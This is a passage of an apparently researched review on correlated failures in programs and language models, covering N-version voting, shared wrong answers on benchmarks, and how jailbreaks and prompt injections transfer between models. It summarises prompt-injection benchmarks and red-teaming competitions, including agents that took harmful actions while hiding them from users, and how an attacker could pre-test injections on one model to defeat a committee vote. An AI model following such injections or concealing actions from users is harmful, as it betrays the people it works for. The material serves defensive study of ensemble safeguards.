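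They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand. Most of the 34 programs that failed on one problem had the same flaw, even though their 16 different failure patterns made them look diverse. The programs had to decide whether values on a grid were connected, but most relied on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, without examining how the values were arranged.

*Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) covers only three problems but uses thousands of programs for each, written by 14 language models and by people who submitted solutions to a contest website before such models were common. It pairs the programs and counts a failure only when both are wrong. This standard is more generous than a majority vote, which the paper does not test, because a real system would need some way to tell which of two conflicting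 answers is right.

The measure is the average failure rate of one program divided by the rate at which both programs in a pair fail on the same input. For programs that fail once in 10,000 inputs, independence would give a ratio of 10,000. On a problem about number sequences, pairs of human-written programs reached 168, pairs of model-written programs 3,345, and pairs with one of each 6,342. But on another problem, at a failure rate of one in 100,000, human pairs did better than model pairs, with a ratio of 2,093 compared with 1,206.

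Mixed pairs do better because the inputs that are hard for human programmers differ from those that are hard for models. On the number-sequence problem, nearly three-quarters of the test inputs (3,725) each caused about 43% of the human programs to fail, but only about 2.5% of the programs from commercial models. Some mixed pairs failed together less often than they would have if their failures were independent, which the 1989 refinement of Eckhardt and Lee's model allows.

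Both studies found that programs from the same source fail together more often than chance would predict, and that mixing sources helps more than adding programs from one source. They differ on how much mixing languages helps. On the number-sequence problem, Almeida and colleagues found that pairing C++ with Java gave a ratio of about 44,000, compared with 4,790 for model-written pairs chosen without regard to language. These ratios come from pools of nearly perfect programs, in which a few remaining faults can dominate the result. Almeida and colleagues warn about such extremes. In one case the ratio exceeded 2.9 million because a weak model's program and a reliable human one failed in unrelated places, but almost all of the pair's reliability came from the human program. The modest gains that Nogueira and colleagues measured across 224 problems are probably a better guide to how much a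 vote would help.

### Ordinary use and attack

Voting can still make N-version programming more reliable when the programs' failures are dependent. Knight and Leveson's programs failed about 700 times per million inputs on average, while groups of three that voted failed about 40 times, roughly a 17-fold improvement. If programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, groups of three would have failed only about once per million. For the NASA programs, Bishop gives about a 4-fold improvement, while the figures in Knight and Leveson's reply imply about 30-fold. For a later flight-control experiment with Rockwell, where more thorough testing had left fewer shared faults, Bishop reports a 13-fold improvement, or 58-fold when the voting system also corrected errors along the way.

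Whether voting is worth its cost depends on the alternatives. Knight and Leveson argued in 1990 that almost nobody had compared it with spending the same money on better testing or formal verification of one program. Coding agents can cheaply write extra versions for a vote, but they can also cheaply generate many programs from which to keep the best. Nogueira and colleagues found that the best single model was at least as reliable as any combination.

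All these gains are averages over test inputs that nobody chose to defeat the vote. In the experiment with coding agents, the 419 inputs caused nearly all the triples' failures but made up only about 0.04% of the million, so a triple would seldom receive one by chance. An attacker who knew about the circle mistake could supply three nearly collinear points every time. Against such inputs, using a random triple instead of a random program from the pool lowers the chance of failure only from 37.5% to 31.3%, whereas in ordinary use it removes two-thirds of all failures. A triple that contains two of the 18 programs fails on every such input.

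The 27 programs with no recorded failures are not necessarily safe. A million random tests without a failure suggest a failure rate below about three in a million, but several programs could still share a fault that only rarer inputs trigger. Attackers tend to try inputs at the extremes of what a program accepts, where failures overlap more. Nogueira and colleagues found that 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on inputs at the limits of what each problem allows. The average excess over chance rose from about 2 standard deviations to 3.4.

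## Do different language models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions?

Programs written by different language models often share faults. But most committees of models vote on answers to questions, where their mistakes may overlap more or less than in programming. Researchers can measure this overlap with ordinary exam questions, which nobody wrote to mislead a model, by counting how often models that err choose the same wrong answer and how often every model errs at once.

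### Agreement on wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly with data from two public leaderboards. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models each answered 14,042 four-option multiple-choice questions. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-hosting company, 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options.

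Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option. On HELM, the average pair agreed 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for models choosing at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the average pair agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random choice.

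Some wrong options are more plausible than others, so two students who had never met would probably also choose the same wrong answer more than a third of the time. The 60% figure therefore does not show that models are unusually alike. But shared errors affect a vote whatever their cause. If two of three models are wrong, the wrong answer wins when they choose the same option. At HELM's average rate, this would happen in about 60% of those cases, compared with 33% if the models chose among the wrong options at random.

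When two models both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they came from the same company, but on HELM the difference was only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy had a larger effect there. Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed, and that two models each one standard deviation more accurate would do so for 74%. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added about 7 points and a shared base architecture about 8, while the same increase in accuracy added about 5.

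Accuracy may have an effect partly because weak models make many scattered mistakes, which disappear as models improve. The questions that strong models still miss are more likely to have a tempting wrong option. The answer key may also be wrong for some of these questions, in which case models that all give the correct answer will appear to share an error.

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and on those they chose the same wrong option 99.87% of the time. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A developer who put both on a committee for variety would in effect count one model's errors twice.

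Shared errors also affect models used as judges. Kim and colleagues took the most accurate model from each company and used its answers to mark the other models' work. The judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. A panel of judges can make the same error when most of them share the mistake.

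Much larger groups of models sometimes fail together. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of more than 12,000 hard exam questions. Every model was wrong on 160 of them, or about 1.3%. If the models had chosen among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one on a typical question. The actual share was spread roughly evenly between 23% and 100%, and on some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer.

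### Polling models when nobody can check the answer

In *Consensus is Not Verification*, Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy a vote gains or loses, which agreement on errors alone does not show. They tested five openly available models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). They used four sets of questions with two possible answers: BoolQ, which tests factual knowledge; Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense; the yes-or-no questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems; and a new set of forecasting questions about events after the models' training data ended.

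Each model answered each question 25 times, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues combined the answers in five ways. One is a majority vote, which counts all answers equally. Two others use the model's stated confidence, either by taking the most confident answer or by giving confident answers more weight. A fourth gives more weight to answers that the model predicts will be popular.

The fifth rule, Surprisingly Popular, chooses the answer that gets more votes than the voters predicted. It is meant for questions on which an informed minority knows that most people are wrong. For example, 80% of a group might say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, when the group's average prediction was that 92% would. "No" gets 20% of the votes instead of the predicted 8%, so the rule correctly chooses "no".

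The table gives the results averaged across the models. Its last column uses whichever of the five rules did best on each test, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Test | Questions | Single answer | Majority of 25 | Best of five rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 100 | 72.0% | 73.6% | 74.0% |
| Forecasting | 100 | 50.7% | 50.1% | 52.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 35 | 19.7% | 18.9% | 19.3% |
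| Com2Sense (four models) | 100 | 63.7% | 46.4% | 49.7% |

Even the best rule added no more than about two percentage points. Pooling all five models, for 125 votes per question, brought no consistent gain either. But with only 100 questions, the margin of error on each model's voting score is close to 10 points in either direction, so the tests could easily have missed a real gain of a few points. The preprint's abstract concludes that polling cannot make answers more truthful. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, apparently a later version of the same work, claims only that it usually does not, which fits the data better.

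On the forecasting questions, the models did no better than a coin toss, so a vote had little knowledge to combine. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, which helps explain why these models scored far below 50% on questions with two options. Results on questions selected this way cannot show how often voting reinforces errors in ordinary use.

The large drop on Com2Sense is hard to reconcile with another result from Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. One model gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, but its majority vote was right on only 38.9% of the questions. Even if the model was always right on those questions, its answers to the rest would have to average about 39% correct. Many of the votes would then be close, and small changes would be enough to change the winning answer. Yet raising the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices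 are, from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the winning answer in only 1.5% of cases on this test. Part of the drop may come from a difference in how the experiment scored single answers and votes.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also asked each model what percentage of language models would answer yes. These predictions closely matched the actual votes, but a model's confidence in its own answer was only weakly related to whether the answer was correct. This undermines rules that rely on confidence, because a confident answer is often popular among the models without being correct.

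In another experiment, the models read strings of 32 random characters and had to choose A, B, C or D. There was no right answer, but some pairs of models still agreed more often than chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the highest agreement between two models was 0.35. If the models chose all four letters equally often, that pair would agree about 51% of the time instead of 25%. Shared knowledge or misconceptions cannot explain this agreement, so the models must respond to some features of the text in similar ways.

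### The ceiling on choosing among answers

A majority check always returns an answer that at least one member gave. So does a router, a program that sends each question to the model it expects to do best, and so does a cascade, which asks a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the first seems unsure. None of them can be right when every member is wrong. If β is the co-failure rate, the share of questions on which this happens, then

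accuracy ≤ 1 − β.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, uses this limit to work out the most that a developer could gain by combining models. The best possible rule would find a correct answer whenever one existed, so its advantage over the best single model is

maximum gain = P(best model wrong) − β.

Suppose the best model gets 10% of questions wrong, including 2% that every model gets wrong. A router, vote or cascade can then improve on the best model by at most 8 percentage points. This limit does not apply when another model reads the models' answers and writes a new one, since it might produce a correct answer that none of them gave.

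The formula is older than language models, as Chen acknowledges. It is useful because a developer can estimate β by grading the candidate models on a sample of questions before building a system to combine them. But 1 − β is only an upper limit, and the accuracy of a majority vote may be far below it.

### Why pairwise correlation is not enough

Developers often use the average correlation between pairs of models' errors to decide whether the models are worth combining. With three or more models, this average doesn't determine how often they all fail together or how often a vote among them fails. Chen proves this for joint failures with an example that also works for votes.

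Two groups of three voters answer yes-or-no questions, and each voter is wrong half the time. The number of wrong voters is always odd in one group and always even in the other. Each group has four possible combinations of right and wrong voters, all equally likely.

| Odd number wrong | Majority | Even number wrong | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | right | Nobody | right |
| Only B | right | A and B | wrong |
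| Only C | right | A and C | wrong |
| A, B and C | wrong | B and C | wrong |

In both groups, A, B and C are each wrong in two of the four cases, or 50% of the time. Any two of them are wrong together in one case out of four, or 25% of the time, which is what independence predicts (50% × 50%). Someone who checked the voters in pairs would find no correlation in either group and could not tell the groups apart. Yet the majority is wrong 25% of the time in the odd group and 75% of the time in the even group, compared with 50% if all three voters were fully independent.

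The co-failure rates rank the two groups in the opposite order. All three voters are wrong 25% of the time in the odd group and never in the even group. At least one voter in the even group is therefore always right, which gives the group a ceiling of 100%, but its majority vote is right only 25% of the time.

Real models are unlikely to follow such a neat pattern. But a developer who has graded every model on the same questions can count the vote's failures directly, and so has little reason to infer them from correlations.

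### The corrected co-failure rate

In a June 2026 preprint, Chen reported how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed on the same problem. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, all the models appeared to fail on the same 17 of the 330 problems that every model had answered, or 5.2%. This was about 2.5 times the rate predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of language models. Chen took the excess as evidence of a weakness shared by all the models.

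In September, Chen published an audit of these results in *When Every Model Is Wrong at Once, No Ensemble Can Win* (2026) and traced all 17 cases to evaluation errors. The grading was defective in 16 of them. For example, some reference answers had a form, such as "x=5" or "864 inches²", that no response could match. In the other case, the answer had been cut short. The corrected co-failure rate is 0 out of 330.

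Most of the other tests changed in the same way:

| Test | All models wrong, June | All models wrong, September |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 17 of 330 | 0 of 330 |
| MATH-Hard, harder mathematics | 13 of 298 | none |
| Competitive programming | 5 of 63 | none |
| Graduate-level science without answer options | 10 of 79 | 0 of 54 |
| MMLU-Pro | 1 of 124 | 1 of 124 |

For the science test, Chen removed the options from multiple-choice questions. Ten questions appeared to be co-failures, meaning that every model got them wrong, but most of these could not be answered without the options. A panel of five models judged the answers to the 54 questions that remained after screening. Under the panel's usual majority rule, there were no co-failures. There were four if all five judges had to accept an answer. The one remaining co-failure on MMLU-Pro is also doubtful, because independent raters found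 the question ambiguous.

The errors affected many more MATH-500 problems than the 17, because the best model's score rose from 83.6% to 98.8%, a much larger change than 17 problems could produce. With a co-failure rate of zero, the most any rule could add to the best model's score fell from 11.2 percentage points to 1.2.

The grading fault was itself a common-mode failure, because all 67 models were graded against the same answer key. A bad entry made them all fail, whatever they answered. A measure of correlation cannot distinguish this from a mistake the models really share, so someone has to read the questions to tell which occurred.

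The correction doesn't affect the ceiling or the three-voter example, since both are arithmetic. It does remove the evidence for the preprint's main empirical finding, that current models often all fail together on open-ended questions. Chen now describes such shared failures as rare. Even so, finding no shared failures in 330 problems is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1%.

The co-failure rate also depends on the size of the pool. It counts only the questions that every model gets wrong, so adding a model can lower it but never raise it. A committee of three will therefore usually have a higher rate than a pool of 67 that includes the same three models. On multiple-choice tests, lucky guesses also lower the rate for large pools. If 15 models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right nearly 99% of the time.

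The audit also gives reason to be cautious about other measurements of shared errors. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that when several models missed a problem from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. Agreement this frequent is unlikely to be chance, because a mathematics problem has almost unlimited possible wrong answers, but it could come from correct answers that the grader failed to recognise as well as from shared mistakes. Faulty answer keys are less likely to explain most of Kim and colleagues' results on HELM, where some pairs of models gave the same wrong answers on more than a fifth of all questions.

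### When some member is right but the vote is wrong

A very low co-failure rate is compatible with the evidence that models share mistakes. A co-failure requires every model in the group to be wrong, while a majority vote fails if just over half of them choose the same wrong answer.

A majority vote can be wrong much more often than all the models are wrong together. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that specialists had reviewed. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which makes the co-failure rate 1.6%, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%.

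The vote failed on about 48 questions. No model answered correctly on about 5 of these. On the other 43 or so, at least one model did, but the others outvoted it. When models erred together, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so their mistakes tended to form a majority instead of splitting the vote. Some of the 48 failures may reflect mistakes in the answer key, since only one specialist reviewed the questions in most areas of law.

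The best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 90.5%, about 6 points more than the vote. A weak model's vote counts as much as a strong one's, so several weak models that make the same mistake can outvote a strong model that answers correctly. Chen's preprint has a similar result for MMLU-Pro. Across all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models, a majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. This is a demanding comparison because the best member is chosen after the scores are known.

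Mixing models can help when they are about equally accurate. Chen selected six models with accuracies between 74% and 86.5% on the same test. Combining answers from three different models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than combining three answers from the best one. The gain varied from 1 to 5 points depending on how Chen divided the data, and it was smaller and not statistically significant on MATH-500.

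To get close to the ceiling, a system would have to pick the right member for each question. Chen tried four routers on a mixture of easier tests, and none did clearly better than always using the best single model. One router, a language model given each question and a description of every candidate's strengths, chose the same candidate every time. The wording of a question apparently gives little indication of which model will answer it correctly. A checker with outside information, such as a program that runs proposed code, may do better because it does not have to rely on the models to judge which answer is right.

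A low co-failure rate therefore gives little assurance that a majority check is safe, because an attacker only needs a majority of the models to give the same wrong answer. For the 15 models in the Colombian test, that means eight. On some ordinary questions, several models already favour the same wrong answer without an attack.

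## Does an input that misleads one model mislead the others?

An attacker who wants to mislead most of a mixed committee with a single input depends on transfer, where an input made to mislead one model also misleads another. Transfer lets an attacker prepare an attack on a publicly downloadable model and then use it on one that runs only on a company's servers.

Published transfer rates range from 0% to 100%. Much of the variation comes from the type of attack and from how hard it was to mislead the first model.

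### Image classifiers

Researchers first studied transfer in image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "7" to a picture. A change too slight for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label, and the same altered picture often misleads other classifiers. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many of these changes two models have in common.

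A small picture of a handwritten digit consists of 784 numbers, one for each pixel, so a change to it is a direction in a space of 784 dimensions. For each picture, Tramèr and colleagues looked for misleading directions at right angles to one another, so that they would not count the same change twice. They found 44 on average for one network, and about 25 of these also misled a second network. Random mixtures of the directions misled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. The two networks therefore share a large region of misleading changes, and an attacker does not have to find a rare one that works on both. The overlap was smaller for a pair of convolutional networks, a design better suited to images. About 15 directions worked on the first network, and only about 2 worked on both.

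Tramèr and colleagues also measured where models' boundaries between labels lie. Moving from a typical digit toward the nearest digit of a different kind, they reached one simple classifier's boundary after about 4 units of distance. The boundaries of two other classifiers lay less than 1 unit from that boundary. A change that goes well past one model's boundary will therefore usually cross the others too. The closeness of the boundaries is perhaps unsurprising, since accurate models have to separate the same digits. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions another explanation, from 2019, that different models learn similar "non-robust features", which are patterns that help to predict the label but that a small change can disturb.

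However, an input that misleads one model does not always mislead another. Tramèr and colleagues made a version of the digit pictures on which misleading changes did not transfer between two simple kinds of model, so two models can both be easy to mislead without sharing the same weaknesses. If developers could train language models to differ in this way, a committee of them might resist attacks that would defeat any one member.

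### Similar representations

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) tested jailbreaks on 20 openly available language models from three families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer harmful requests it was trained to refuse. Each model answered 10,329 of these prompts ten times, and another model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave. The average score measures how strong a jailbreak is against that model.

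To compare the models' internal workings, Angell and colleagues gave them the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's representations, the lists of numbers it computes as it reads. For each prompt, they found the 100 other prompts with the closest representations in each model. They measured the similarity between two models by how much these sets of neighbours overlapped.

A jailbreak's strength on one model was a better predictor of its success on another when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The link between similarity and transfer was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

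A correlation like this could have many causes, so Angell and colleagues also deliberately made models more similar, by training one to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. In one pair, this raised the similarity from 0.28 to 0.42, on a scale where 1 means identical neighbours. In all three pairs, jailbreaks that worked on the imitator became more likely to work on the model it imitated. Because the training used only harmless instructions, the imitator seems to have acquired the weakness along with ordinary behaviour. Developers often train small models on the outputs of larger ones, and a committee of such models may share weaknesses even if each had separate safety training.

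These results do not show how often a vote would fail. Angell and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful on the second model if any one of ten answers was harmful. If p(x), the chance of failure on a given input, were 7%, the jailbreak would count as successful about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ = 52%), but a majority check would block it nearly every time.

### Attacks in the text and attacks inside the model

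Earlier studies had found that text jailbreaks could transfer between language models, but that altered images did not seem to transfer between models that read both images and text. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) suggest that transfer depends on where the attack takes effect. A change to the input can transfer because every model receives the same input, while a change to a model's internal numbers usually cannot, because each model arranges those numbers differently. They argue that altered images behave like changes to the internal numbers because each model converts pictures into those numbers in its own way.

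They illustrate this with a simplified model that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and then takes a weighted sum:

f(x) = w · φ(x).

A second model can hold the same information in a different arrangement, Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is a matrix that converts one arrangement into the other. If its weights are Qᵀw, the two conversions cancel out:

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two models give the same output for every input, so any misleading change to the input affects both equally. If an attacker instead adds a vector d to each model's internal numbers, the first model's output changes by w · d and the second's by w · Qd, which is generally a different amount. If Q is a random rotation, the second model's output is as likely to move away from the attacker's goal as toward it. The attack that works best on the first model has an average effect on the second that is about √(2/(πH))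 times as large, where H is the number of internal numbers. For H = 4,096, a common size for language models, this is about 1.2%.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real models differ by more than a rotation, but their experiments mostly agree with the theory. They found vectors that made one language model comply with harmful requests, then inserted the same vectors into other models of the same internal size. The vectors mostly had no effect there, though they had also worked unevenly on the models they were made for. They did transfer among 13 versions of one Llama model that differed only in their additional training. Those versions still had very similar internal numbers, with an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

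A text attack that misleads some models may work very well on others or not at all. Gupta and colleagues optimised each string of characters against two models and tried it on 14 others. A single string's success rate ranged from 0% on some of these models to 100% on others, and tended to be higher on models built from the same language model.

Someone who plants a persuasive passage in a web page or an email has no access to the models' internal vectors and attacks only through text, which is the same for every copy that reads it. Differences between models that block attacks on internal vectors protect against such a passage only if they also change how a model responds to the words.

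Wording that people can read may transfer between models better than strings produced by optimisation. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes strings that a program optimised against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. One type succeeded 61% of the time on that model and 25% on a larger Qwen model, but less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such strings presumably depend on the quirks of one model family. Readable wording, such as a false appeal to authority, works through its meaning, which models trained on similar text are likely to understand in similar ways.

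### The TRAP benchmark

A web agent is a model that carries out tasks on websites, such as finding an event in a calendar. Because other people can write on many of those sites, an attacker can place an instruction in material that the model reads while working for someone else. This is called prompt injection. Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested six models on copies of six popular websites, including Gmail, Amazon and LinkedIn. Their paper, *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning.

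The 630 test cases paired each of 18 ordinary tasks with each of 35 injections that used various kinds of persuasion. An injection succeeded if the agent clicked a planted link or button that led to the attacker's site. All six models date from 2025. The last column of the table averages the published transfer rates from each model to the other five.

| Model | Released in 2025 | Tasks completed without an attack | Injections that succeeded | Average transfer to other models |
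|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August | 89% | 13% | 82.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April | 22% | 17% | 70.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | February | 83% | 20% | 68.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | August | 61% | 27% | 55.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June | 61% | 30% | 51.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | May | 67% | 43% | 39.1% |

Injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on the other models 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 39.1% for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1. Korgul and colleagues conclude that an attacker can develop injections against the most robust model and expect them to work on weaker ones.

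Much of this asymmetry arises because the two models followed very different numbers of injections. GPT-5 followed 80 and DeepSeek-R1 followed 273, and the published transfer rates imply that both followed the same 71. Those 71 are 89% of GPT-5's total but only 26% of DeepSeek-R1's. Even if DeepSeek-R1 had followed every injection that GPT-5 did, the second figure would have been only 29%. The same effect explains why the last column of the table falls steadily as the success rates rise.

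Llama 4 Maverick resisted more injections than Claude did, and the ones that succeeded against it transferred slightly better. But it completed only 22% of its ordinary tasks, so it probably ignored many injections because it was a poor web agent, not because it recognised them as attacks. Its results are therefore weak evidence that only unusually powerful attacks succeed against robust models.

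However, GPT-5 and Claude both followed 72 of the same injections, compared with about 16 if they had failed independently (80 × 128 / 630). The injections took two visual forms, which may explain part of this excess. One form accounts for 77 of GPT-5's 80 failures and 113 of Claude's 128. If half of the injections had that form and the models failed independently within each form, they would have shared about 28 failures. Most of the overlap must therefore come from something else, such as particular tasks or wording.

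Changes in wording can affect all the models together. When Korgul and colleagues adapted 35 injections to one of the tasks, the success rate rose on all six models, and the average went from 3.3% to 18.6%. On a second task, the average rose from 6.7% to 16.7%, but GPT-5 and Claude became no easier to mislead. The samples are small, and Korgul and colleagues caution against generalising from them.

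### A vote among three of the models

We can use the rates that Korgul and colleagues published to estimate how a committee would have done, though they did not test one. Suppose that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and DeepSeek-R1 vote on each action, and that the attack succeeds if at least two of them follow the injection.

If the three models failed independently, with rates a, b and c, the vote would fail with probability

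ab + ac + bc − 2abc.

Each of the first three terms is the chance that both models in a pair fail. Adding them triple-counts the case in which all three models fail, so the last term subtracts that case twice. With rates of 13%, 20% and 43%, the result is 14.6%.

At the other extreme, the failures could be fully nested, meaning that every injection that misleads GPT-5 also misleads Claude, and every one that misleads Claude also misleads DeepSeek-R1. At least two models then fail exactly when Claude does, so the vote has Claude's failure rate of 20%, which is worse than using GPT-5 alone.

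In the published counts, GPT-5 and Claude shared 72 successful injections, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 shared 71, and Claude and DeepSeek-R1 shared 107. Between 63 and 71 injections therefore succeeded against all three models, and the vote would have failed on 108 to 124 of the 630 pairs (17.1% to 19.7%), close to the fully nested case.

| System | Share of injections that succeed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 13% |
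| Vote, if failures were independent | 14.6% |
| Vote, from the published overlaps | 17.1% to 19.7% |
| Vote, if failures were fully nested | 20% |
| One of the three models, chosen at random | 25% |

The vote does better than picking one of the three models at random, so it would help someone who did not know which was the most robust. But it would not have beaten GPT-5 even if the models had failed independently, because two weaker models can outvote the strongest one. The vote among the 15 models on Colombian law likewise did worse than the best of them.

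All these rates assume that the attacker doesn't test the injections before sending them. An attacker could try them on GPT-5, which is publicly available, and keep the 80 that work. To win the vote, each of these needs to mislead only one of the other two models. 90% of them worked on Claude, so the attacker would win at least 90% of the time, and every time if DeepSeek-R1 failed on all the injections that Claude resisted. If GPT-5 voted with any other two of the six models, the attacker would still win at least 79% of the time.

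This estimate assumes an injection that worked once will work again. Korgul and colleagues ran the full set only once, although they removed most of the randomness from the models' choices. On a sample of 120 tasks, the overall success rate varied by less than 3 percentage points across three runs, but the individual successes may have varied more. A real committee would also need a way to combine the actions of agents that might be on different web pages. Experiments that attack whole committees test these points more directly.

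### Two public competitions

In TRAP, the researchers wrote the injections themselves. Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs public competitions in which people with very different methods try to mislead the same models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results of one held in March and April of that year. Almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Some participants placed instructions in material that the agents would read, and others addressed the agents directly.

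The organisers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had worked on the more robust models were the most likely to work elsewhere, and models from the same company had similar weaknesses. One template, with only the request changed, succeeded in 58% of the simulated jobs on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on each of Cohere's Command-R and Meta's Llama 3.3. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that shared weaknesses could make different AI systems fail together.

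*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition on prompt injection, in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, mostly from 2025. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave its user no sign of it. 8,648 attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could see the conversation leading up to the injection, which real attackers usually cannot, but they had only one chance to influence the agent per conversation.

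Dziemian and colleagues selected 2,679 successful attacks and ran them against all 13 models and two more. Of the 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, an open model, worked 25% to 64% of the time on weaker models, but only 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and never on Opus 4.5. As in TRAP, some of this asymmetry arises because the models differ in vulnerability. In the whole collection, 53% of attacks succeeded against Qwen and 2.5% against Opus, so almost any set of attacks would have done better on Qwen. Because only 44 attacks came from Opus, each of their transfer rates has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points.

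One group of 63 nearly identical attacks included successes on 9 models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the same idea, with small changes, worked on models from several companies. No single text may have misled all nine, since each attack needed to succeed only on the model for which it was submitted. But an attacker facing a mixed committee could vary one template to look for a version that misled most of the members at once.

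Attacks may transfer less easily than they appeared to in the competition. Participants could see what worked on one model and adapt it for others, so their attacks on different models were often not independent. One person contributed all 63 attacks in the largest group. People who already knew the same techniques may also have come up with similar attacks separately.

Repeating an attack on the model it had originally fooled did not always work either. For the Claude and GPT models, the success rate on a second run was 50% or more. If an attack works exactly half the time, its p(x) is one half, and adding identical copies makes no difference. But an average of one half could also come from a mixture of attacks that almost always work and attacks that succeeded once by luck. Dziemian and colleagues ran each attack only once per model, which isn't enough to distinguish these two cases. An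 attacker could find the reliable attacks by trying each one several times.

### Attacks that do not transfer

Dziemian and colleagues also released 95 attacks that had succeeded on Qwen but on none of the closed models, which their developers do not offer for download. These attacks prove that an input can mislead one model without misleading the rest. They are little evidence of how often this happens, because Dziemian and colleagues chose them for this property. If the models behaved as they did in the test, a majority vote among Qwen and two of the closed models would defeat all 95 attacks.

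*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that some prompts reliably jailbreak only one of two identically trained models. A prompt counts as reliable if it succeeds at least nine times in ten. The paper describes these differences as threshold crossings, not reversals. A prompt might, for example, succeed 95% of the time on one model and 80% on the other. That difference would not help a majority check, because both rates are well above one half. Reliable jailbreaks carried over more often between models built on the same base than between models built on different bases.

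The software around a model can also affect whether an attack succeeds. *INFUSE* (2026) repeated attacks that had succeeded on agents built with one program, using the same models and tasks in two other programs, Claude Code and Codex CLI. Only 102 of 456 attacks (22.4%) succeeded again. Some of this drop may not be due to the software, since attacks can fail on a second try even when nothing changes. Still, it suggests that two agents running the same model in different software are not always vulnerable to the same attacks.

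Other attacks transfer well to some models and poorly to others. *Heads of Security* (2026) describes automated attackers trained against GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. One attacker's fixed set of 100 injections succeeded 91% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 75% on the larger GPT-OSS-120B, while success on other models varied widely. Nobody had adapted the injections to these models, so a low rate would not show that a model could resist adapted ones. In *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, the method with the best average transfer succeeded about 43% of the time.

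With this much variation, a developer cannot judge a mixed committee by the number of companies whose models it includes. The developer would have to count the attacks that mislead most of the members at once, and even that count would include only known attacks.

### Newer models

Developers have made their models more resistant since these tests. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) describes an automated attacker that OpenAI uses to find weaknesses in its models and train against them. One type of attack it found worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol. If other developers don't train against the same attacks, their models may remain vulnerable to them, and fewer inputs would then mislead both their models and OpenAI's.

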